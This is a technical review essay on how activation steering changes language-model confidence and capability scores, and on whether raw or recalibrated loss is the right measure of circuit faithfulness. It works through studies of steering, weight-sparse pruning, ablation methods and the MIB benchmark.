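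The models generated text at a temperature of 1 in the tests of mathematics, instruction following, fluency, relevance and safety. At that temperature, flattening the token probabilities can by itself greatly lower scores. Suppose a solution requires 100 correct tokens in a row, and the model gives each a probability of 99.9 percent against a single alternative. It then completes the solution about 90 percent of the time. If steering halves every logit gap, each probability falls to 96.9 percent, and the model succeeds only about 4 percent of the time. The correct token still ranks first at every step, so always choosing the top token would give a perfect solution. The reported declines in these tests could therefore be partly or wholly due to reduced confidence.

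When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to matching ones in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the models still expressed the concept about as well under most steering methods, but their other scores often fell further than in English. The simplest method adds the difference between two average activations. It lowered the smaller model's fluency by 0.58 points on a two-point scale, compared with 0.26 in English.

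Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy in the smaller model, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the steered concept and the tested ability. A change in temperature can't explain these results, but a bias towards certain option letters could.

Sampling settings don't seem to explain all the damage. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tests steering for verb tense and aspect, and also has the models generate text at a temperature of 0.7, choosing only among the most probable tokens. This should help if steering has flattened the output probabilities, but it had no consistent effect on how often the text degenerated. The temperature was preset, though, and a steered model might need a different one.

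A change of scale can also distort measurements of the intended effect. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama2-7B chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and measured the logit difference between the desired answer and the other one. Steering was meant to raise this difference but lowered it on about a third of the questions.

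Flattening could explain some of these cases. If steering added 1 to every difference and then shrank the result to 60 percent, a difference of 3 would become 2.4, which counts as a move in the wrong direction, while a difference of −3 would rise to −1.2. If flattening were the cause, the questions that moved the wrong way would mostly be ones where the model already favoured the desired answer. Braun and colleagues also call for testing on unrelated benchmarks such as MMLU.

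### Accuracy and calibration scores side by side

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports accuracy, calibration error and loss together on multiple-choice questions. The paper's own method, CORAL, uses a small network that reads the model's activations and predicts how far each option's probability is from the truth, then adds these corrections to the probabilities. It leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it is not steering in the sense used here. Because the small network reads activations, it can supply information missing from the output, which ordinary recalibration can't do.

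One of the comparison methods, inference-time intervention (ITI), steers by shifting the activations of attention heads. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The few-shot rows are for the unsteered model with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test and method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, few-shot | 61.43% | 3.18% | 0.576 | 0.197 |
| RACE, ITI | 61.45% | 11.97% | 0.684 | 0.178 |
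| RACE, CORAL | 74.93% | 3.08% | 0.551 | 0.156 |
| CommonsenseQA, few-shot | 73.71% | 15.00% | 0.635 | 0.184 |
| CommonsenseQA, ITI | 66.69% | 16.29% | 0.684 | 0.217 |
| CommonsenseQA, CORAL | 74.38% | 8.78% | 0.606 | 0.183 |

On the reading test RACE, ITI leaves accuracy unchanged but almost quadruples the ECE, which suggests that it changes only confidence. However, the Brier score improves, whereas only rescaling the logits of a nearly calibrated model should make that score worse. Measuring the loss after recalibration would help to resolve this conflict. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy falls by 7 points, which a change of temperature alone can't explain.

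### Confidence stated in words

A chat model can express confidence through the probability it assigns to its answer or by writing a number such as "90 percent". Steering can change the written number without affecting the answer's probability or the model's ability to find the answer.

The token probability of a model's answer and the confidence it states can differ greatly. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared both with how often the model was right on mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 68.4 percent for the token probability and 14.9 percent for the stated confidence.

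In *Wired for Overconfidence*, the model answers a question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step. The researchers steered only the second step, at the ten components that contributed most to inflated ratings. The answers were already fixed, so this experiment can't show whether steering harms ability. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Strength | Qwen2.5-3B, ECE | Qwen2.5-3B, Brier score | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE | Llama-3.2-3B, Brier score |
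|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Calibration improves up to a moderate steering strength, then levels off or worsens. The pattern was similar for most other combinations of model and dataset, although Llama's ECE on MMLU was still falling at a strength of 0.8.

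When the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, Llama's ECE on PopQA improved but its Brier score got worse. The Brier score also depends on how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the ratings almost certainly became less informative. Replacing the components' outputs with a fixed average gave almost the same scores (ECE 0.018, Brier 0.161). Strong steering may therefore have pushed the ratings towards a single number close to the model's overall accuracy, regardless of the question.

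Miao and Ungar also asked models to rate their confidence without solving the problem. On mathematics problems, steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45 percent to 18 percent or raised it to 86 percent, depending on the sign of the vector. The direction for stated confidence was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted whether the model would be right, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

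When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, stronger steering of the rating also reduced accuracy. Miao and Ungar connect this with a change in geometry, since the directions for confidence and accuracy opposed each other under this prompt, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. This is evidence that steering confidence can interfere with ability. But the models generated responses at temperature 1, so flatter token probabilities could have caused part of the drop.

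Miao and Ungar got their best calibration by choosing a different steering strength for each question. They used a probe on the unsteered activations to predict the model's chance of success, then set the strength to produce a matching confidence rating. For Mistral-7B, the ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percent. As with a temperature chosen for each input, part of that gain comes from the probe's information about the question.

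### Recalibrating a steered model

No published study appears to have fitted a correction to a steered model's token probabilities and then measured its loss on unrelated tasks. *Wired for Overconfidence* fits corrections only to the unsteered model's stated ratings. In all four settings, Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than the best steering. For Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions, the ECE was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with the best steering.

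A researcher could run this missing experiment on multiple-choice tests by applying the usual recalibration procedure at each steering strength. For mathematics problems, the researcher could fit a temperature to the steered model on separate text, then generate the solutions again at that temperature. Any accuracy this restored would have been lost to miscalibration.

A correction that recovers an ability may also cancel the steering. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, the offset that restores the original loss also removes the steering vector's entire effect on the output. Temperature scaling preserves the steered model's ranking of tokens, so it can correct the confidence while keeping much of the intended change.

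## What raw and recalibrated loss say about a circuit's faithfulness

To test whether a circuit carries out a task, researchers usually keep its components intact, ablate the rest of the network and score the output. This can remove thousands of components at once, so the output's confidence may shift a great deal even if the circuit does carry out the task. Whether a circuit passes can therefore depend on whether researchers recalibrate the output before scoring it.

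### Two arguments about the right loss

The argument for raw loss treats confidence as part of what a circuit has to explain.

1. A circuit is faithful to the extent that, with everything else ablated, it behaves like the full network on the task.
2. The network's behaviour on a prompt includes the probability it gives to each answer, not just its top choice.
3. A circuit that ranks the answers in the same order but gives them different probabilities therefore behaves differently.
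4. A fitted correction belongs to neither the circuit nor the network, so any agreement it produces comes from the researcher.
5. Researchers should therefore score the output exactly as it comes out.

Entropy neurons support the second premise. They mainly regulate confidence, so a circuit that omits them lacks part of the mechanism, and recalibration could hide the omission. The first premise is less secure, because the confidence measured in the test depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit. A circuit can also have a low loss against the correct answers and still differ from the full network, for example by avoiding its mistakes. Strictly, the argument therefore supports using the uncorrected KL divergence from the full network's probabilities rather than the raw task loss.

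The argument for recalibrated loss starts from a narrower claim.

1. The claim under test is that these components carry the information the task needs.
2. To test it, researchers have to ablate all the others.
3. Doing so changes the scale and offset of the logits for reasons unrelated to the claim. For example, the residual stream gets shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number.
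4. A correction with a few fixed parameters can't add information about any prompt.
5. Any loss that the correction removes is therefore no evidence against the claim, and researchers should remove it before scoring.

The third premise is the weak one here, because the scale can also change for reasons that do concern the claim. Suppose a network has 20 identical components, each of which adds 0.25 to the logit gap in favour of the right answer on every prompt. The full network has a gap of 5 and a loss of 0.007. A researcher freezes the normalization and looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. By raw loss, the circuit needs eight components, which give a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127. By recalibrated loss, it needs only one, because multiplying its gap of 0.25 by eight gives the same output as the eight-component circuit.

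Both results are correct, because one component is enough to tell the prompts apart but the network uses all 20 to reach its usual confidence. If each component's signal also had its own random noise, adding components would average the noise out, and recalibrated loss would also be lower for a larger circuit.

Raw loss measures how well the circuit performs, including how well calibrated its confidence is, while recalibrated loss measures how well its output still distinguishes the prompts. Neither measures whether the circuit works in the same way as the full network.

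### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues (2025) faced a choice between raw and recalibrated loss in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They looked for circuits on 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

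Their circuits consist of nodes, which are single entries of the vectors inside the network, such as one neuron's activation or one number that an attention layer adds to the stream. Each node has a fitted parameter between −1 and 1 that determines whether the node stays or takes its mean value over the pretraining data. The same nodes stay for every prompt and token. The pruning algorithm chooses the parameters to minimise

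task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A final search adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target of 0.15. At that target, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

Gao and colleagues found that the pruned models were "often quite uncalibrated", so they fitted a "scale+shift transformation" to the final logits, using 16 steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. They add that it is "unclear whether this is principled to do in general".

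The description of the algorithm gives no formula for the shift, but elsewhere the paper calls the two fitted quantities a logit scale and a logit bias. With two candidate answers and a separate bias for each, the correction amounts to Platt scaling. If all the logits share one bias, only the scale has any effect.

The difference matters because an offset can compensate for a missing part of the mechanism. Suppose a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" keeps one node, which adds 4 to the gap in favour of "she" after a female name and nothing after a male name. The circuit has no preference on male names, and its average loss is 0.356. Shifting every gap by 2 towards "he" makes the gap 2 in favour of the correct pronoun on both kinds of prompt and lowers the loss to 0.127, which meets the target. The low recalibrated loss is justified because the circuit's output does distinguish the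 two kinds of prompt, but the preference for "he" after male names comes entirely from the fitted offset.

In one of the paper's circuits, rescaling a channel can replace an MLP block. The circuit performs the bracket-counting task, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. An attention layer writes the nesting depth to one channel of the residual stream, and the last MLP block uses that channel to compute the logits. Ablating the block raises the task loss, but Gao and colleagues could remove it without this increase by rescaling the channel, which they describe as equivalent to the logit correction.

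To check that the block was redundant, they replaced its output in the unpruned model with a linear function. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for zeroing it, so the linear function avoids nearly four fifths of the loss increase. Leaving the block out of the circuit matters little for explaining where the model stores the nesting depth, but it omits a whole layer from an explanation of how the model arrives at its probabilities. The paper warns that such rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide several features sharing the same node.

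Later material adds little about the correction. The abstract and lay summary of the paper's version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, don't mention calibration. The notes with the released code, OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, list one set of pruning runs as "published algorithm" and another as "published algorithm with logit scaling". This suggests some of the published circuits did not depend on the correction. Comparing the two sets would not isolate its effect, because they also differ in batch size, training length and the number of settings tried. Neither set matches both of the figures in the paper, which are 256 trials and batches of 64.

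For a fixed target, a well-fitted correction never requires a larger circuit and may allow a smaller one. It would change the 16-fold ratio only if it shrank circuits by a larger factor in one kind of model than in the other. Pruning both kinds again without the correction would show whether it does.

### What each combination of losses supports

The table assumes that the researcher scores the circuit and the full network on the same fresh prompts and recalibrates both. A loss is "low" if it is close to the full network's.

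| Raw loss | Recalibrated loss | What a researcher can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | On these prompts and with these replacement values, the circuit performs about as well as the network, including in its confidence. | Whether it makes the same mistakes, works in the same way or performs as well on other prompts |
| High | Low | The circuit's output distinguishes the prompts about as well as the network's does, but its probabilities are wrong. | Whether the circuit lacks components that set the confidence, or the ablation disturbed the scale for other reasons |
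| High | High | The circuit doesn't reproduce the network's performance, even after this correction. | Whether information is missing, the correction is too simple or the replacement values misled later layers |
| Low | High | Something is wrong with the measurement. | Whether the correction overfitted, or the fitting and test prompts differ |

The case in the last row should not occur. A correction can always leave the output unchanged, so with enough data the recalibrated loss can't exceed the raw loss by more than a small sampling error.

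In the second row, the researcher can often learn more from the fitted correction. If a temperature alone repairs the output, the circuit has the right relative preferences, but if the repair needs a large offset, the circuit may lack whatever produces one of the answers, as in the example with "he" and "she". Reporting the fitted numbers with both losses would let readers judge this.

The conclusion in the first row is stronger when the target is the full network's output rather than the correct answers. A low KL divergence on every prompt would then mean that the circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes, but it would not show that the two arrive at their outputs in the same way.

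### Low losses from a different mechanism

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested whether pruned circuits match the models they come from, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The experiments mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one of the three tasks only two of the sparse models had this advantage, and it was smaller. Drori followed the published pruning procedure closely but set ablated nodes to zero instead of their mean values, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

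One test compared an ordinary pronoun task with a nonsense version. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense task, the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for the right answer. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but a method that only uncovered existing abilities should have failed on it altogether.

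The full model's output already separates male from female names, so the pruned model did not create that information. A relabelling that turned "he" into "is" and "she" into "when" would solve the nonsense task. Pruning connected the information to words that there was no reason for the full model to predict. The task loss can't reveal this, because it compares the circuit with the chosen answers. The KL divergence from the full model's output would presumably have been very high. The danger resembles relearning during a deeper repair, except that pruning fits the choice of nodes to remove and leaves the weights unchanged.

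In a related argument, Drori cited earlier work in which choosing a subset of a network with random weights was enough to do well on vision tasks. A search over subsets can therefore produce an ability that training never put there. A commenter on the post objected that searching through random pieces of metal until one works as a screw doesn't prove that a screw's shape is uninformative about its purpose. The commenter also took the cited result to be the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a random network contains small subnetworks that learn well when trained alone. The commenter withdrew the objection after a reply explained that the networks in the cited work had never had their weights trained.

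Drori also compared individual parts before and after pruning. On the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit leaves out the nodes that compute this pattern, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The head still works because its only remaining content nodes respond strongly to names and barely to other words. The full model could not have relied on evenly spread attention, since its head also copies other content. A reader of the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

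Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its value at the end of a sentence in the full model did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Both nodes are part of the full model and help the circuit reach its low loss, but an explanation of what they do in the circuit would be false of the full model.

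The clearest mismatch came from a simplified version of the indirect object task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. The full model was right 89 percent of the time on these prompts and 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name.

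Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from these 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, which means they followed the second rule. Runs with identical settings also produced circuits that behaved completely differently on these prompts.

If one circuit applies the first rule and another applies the second, equally well and with equal confidence, their outputs on opposite-gender prompts are identical. Their raw losses, recalibrated losses and KL divergences from the full model are therefore also identical, whatever correction the researcher fits. Only prompts on which the rules disagree can distinguish the circuits. A circuit can have low raw and recalibrated losses while using the wrong mechanism, and measuring its confidence more carefully on the same prompts would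 not reveal this.

Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit, which averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text, to predict how the model would handle new inputs. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in a code comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the signal until the model used only one. Both predictions held in the unpruned model. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than either the raw or the recalibrated loss, because pruning could not have fit the circuit to those inputs. Gao and colleagues also removed circuits from otherwise intact models and found that the task loss rose sharply, which shows that the models need those nodes but not what the nodes do.

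Gao and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood Research proposed in 2022. Under that test, it should be possible to set a node outside the circuit to any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its mean, without hurting performance. They found this much harder to satisfy. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

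That defence would work for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches a huge number of subsets for ones with a low loss, so it can find the rare cases in which unnatural activations help. The nonsense task seems to be such a case. Still, Drori's results come from zero ablation in small models. Drori concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite.

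Drori criticises the pruning algorithm but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. Researchers can also study sparse models without pruning them for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that most circuit-finding methods analyse components only on the inputs for one behaviour. They instead study single parameters of weight-sparse models.

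### Amplification of weak signals

Pruning also affects confidence through the final normalization. Drori found that the residual stream entering this step had a smaller norm in the pruned models than in the full ones, so the normalization scaled up what was left. A circuit can therefore keep only a few of the many nodes that favour the right answer and still produce a large logit gap.

In the earlier network with 20 identical components, if pruning leaves one component and shortens the stream to an eighth of its length, the normalization multiplies the remaining gap of 0.25 by eight, and the raw loss falls to 0.127 without any fitted correction. That loss is too low to show that the circuit lacks most of the components behind the network's confidence, which raw loss is supposed to show. The attention head that spreads its attention evenly may benefit in the same way. In a seven-word prompt,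 the name gets only a seventh of the head's attention, but a smaller divisor can make up for the weaker signal.

Drori tested this by freezing the divisors at the full model's values. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the larger of two models, the new circuits also did better on prompts whose names had the same gender. In the smaller model, they did worse. This surprised Drori, who still thinks freezing the divisors is right. Drori had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

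There is also little reason to expect freezing to favour the right rule. It prevents a weak signal from counting as a strong one, but a circuit can read the second name just as strongly as the first. Larger circuits may contain more of the original mechanism, or more nodes that contribute to the wrong rule.

Fitting a logit scale to a circuit with frozen divisors would largely defeat the purpose of freezing them, because the scale can amplify the weak signal instead. A researcher who wants the circuit to account for the network's confidence should freeze the divisors and report raw loss. One who only wants to know whether the circuit's output separates the prompts can fit a scale, whose value at least appears in the results.

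Drori also scored each circuit by the share of the model's 20 most important nodes it included, measuring a node's importance by how much task loss rose when that node alone was ablated. All the circuits scored badly. But the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep other activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. If so, part of the rise in loss could be miscalibration, and ranking the nodes by recalibrated loss would show how much.

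### Adversarial ablation

Another commenter on Drori's post had seen similar failures in a different kind of circuit search and blamed ablating everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, a search can find important nodes whose effects cancel when it ablates them together. By selecting which ones to ablate, it can produce almost any result with very few nodes.

Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit gap of 2.20 on every prompt. One node outside the circuit adds 3 to the gap and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the gap at 2.20 and the loss at 0.105, so neither seems to matter. Ablating only the first lowers the gap to −0.80 and raises the loss to 1.171.

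The commenter's remedy is to let an adversary decide which of the other nodes to ablate. If node i has the value h(i) on the current prompt and the replacement value v(i), the test uses

r(i) · h(i) + (1 − r(i)) · v(i)

with r(i) between 0 and 1. An optimiser chooses the r(i) that make the loss as high as possible. The circuit passes only if its loss stays low even then, so the claim that the other nodes don't matter has to hold for partial removal as well as complete removal.

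This would expose several of the failures in Drori's tests. On the nonsense task, the adversary could leave every node in place, since the full model doesn't give the nonsense answers. A circuit that relies on a shortened stream would fail if the adversary restored its length, so the commenter sees no need to freeze the normalization. A circuit that follows the wrong rule for pronouns might still pass, because the full model's mechanism favours the same answer on the prompts used for pruning.

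An adversary with too much freedom would reject good circuits too. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.01 at random on every prompt. Together they typically change the gap by about 0.3. An adversary that chose separately for each prompt could remove the 500 or so that raised the gap, lowering it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore makes the adversary use the same choice for every example in a batch. With 64 prompts in the batch, random effects mostly cancel, and the adversary could lower the average gap by only about 0.5. Sharing one choice across the whole dataset would be better still, but the paper considers this to require too much compute during training.

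The paper uses the method to split a model's weights into simple parts rather than to prune a circuit for one task. According to Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the work, the parts must preserve the model's behaviour even under ablations "adversarially selected to destroy behavior".

An adversary that maximises raw loss may succeed just by changing the scale of the logits, for example by keeping nodes that increase the norm of the residual stream and removing nodes that strengthen the answer. This counts against a circuit meant to explain the network's confidence. If the claim is only about information, the researcher could use recalibrated loss, fitting a new temperature to each choice the adversary makes so that a change of scale doesn't help it.

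### How the ablation and the benchmark affect the score

Even without an adversary, a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the hand-traced circuit for the indirect object task, which had recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

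Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by connections between components but tested it by ablating whole components. Ablating connections gave much higher faithfulness scores, with a median well above 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues ablated every word position instead of only those outside the circuit, and rose when they used more prompts to compute the means.

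Some of the variation comes from how the scores are averaged. The original score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Dividing on each prompt before averaging gave substantially higher figures. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85 percent, but the ratios on the two prompts are 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent.

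Miller and colleagues found that scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A single fitted scale can't fix this variation between prompts because it multiplies every prompt's score by the same factor. It could bring the average to 100 percent while the circuit still scored far above 100 percent on some prompts and below it on others.

They also give an example in which the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. A tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information unchanged, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automatic methods that used resample ablation recovered the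 resample-ablation circuit perfectly, but seemed to make errors when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until researchers specify the ablation and the score. The same reasoning applies to the choice between raw and recalibrated loss. Researchers who count calibrated confidence as part of the task should use raw loss, and those who don't can recalibrate.

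*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, standardises these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It uses counterfactual ablation and defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full network's. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. The benchmark then calculates two scores from the curve of f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

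Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals, finding components that help with a task and finding everything that affects it. In the earlier patching example, restoring the answer with every logit 1.5 times as large gave a score of 125 percent. If a method's circuits scored 125 percent at every size, its CPR would be 1.25, which is better than an exact match with the network would get, and its CMD would be 0.25, which is worse. CMD fits the argument for raw loss better, because it penalises too much confidence as well as too little. Neither score involves recalibration, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of m is perfect.

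The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. This allows a direct check of how often a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The table compares this frequency with how closely each method's circuits match GPT-2 small on the same task. The attribution methods quickly approximate patching every connection separately.

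| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution with counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Exact patching of each connection gave the closest match to GPT-2's behaviour but was worse than random at recovering the known circuit. Mean ablation did far worse than counterfactual ablation at matching behaviour and slightly better at recovery. The behaviour and recovery scores come from different models, so we can't conclude from them that any one circuit combined good behaviour with the wrong parts. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that exact patching did poorly because it needed so much compute that they had to use fewer examples,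 and methods that use counterfactual ablation have an advantage on the behavioural test because the test uses it too. Still, a method's rank on behaviour was a poor guide to its rank on recovering a mechanism.

### How precise an explanation has to be

Whether a loss counts as "low" also depends on how much of the network's performance an explanation should cover. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that researchers only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". At one extreme, counting which tokens tend to follow short sequences of three or four explains almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Yet such a table of counts predicts text worse than GPT-1, a far smaller and older model. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to include every chance effect of training.

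How faithful a circuit looks at the target loss of 0.15 depends heavily on the measure. With two equally common answers, guessing has a loss of 0.693. If the full network's loss is 0.007, as in the example with 20 components, a circuit at the target covers 79 percent of the distance from guessing to the full network. But it gives the wrong answer a typical probability of 14 percent, which is 20 times the network's 0.7 percent. If the circuit ranks the right answer first by the same margin on every prompt, a fitted scale can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the circuit look complete.

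Matching the full network's exact loss isn't always a sensible goal either. Networks memorise many details that improve the loss slightly. Vaintrob's example is a quotation from niche fiction that fans have shared a few dozen times. Since the quotation can occur in both training and test data, memorising it can improve even the test loss. An explanation of how the network handles grammar shouldn't fail for leaving out the quotation.

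Vaintrob therefore suggests choosing a loss level, weakening the network until its own loss reaches that level, and testing the explanation on the weakened network. An earlier training checkpoint could serve as the weakened network. It should still use circuits similar to the original network's, because otherwise the test would evaluate a different mechanism.

Weakening a network until its raw loss reaches a chosen level doesn't ensure that it has lost the finer details. Dividing all its logits by a large enough number would raise the loss to that level but leave every memorised quotation in place. Matching the recalibrated loss instead would rule this out.
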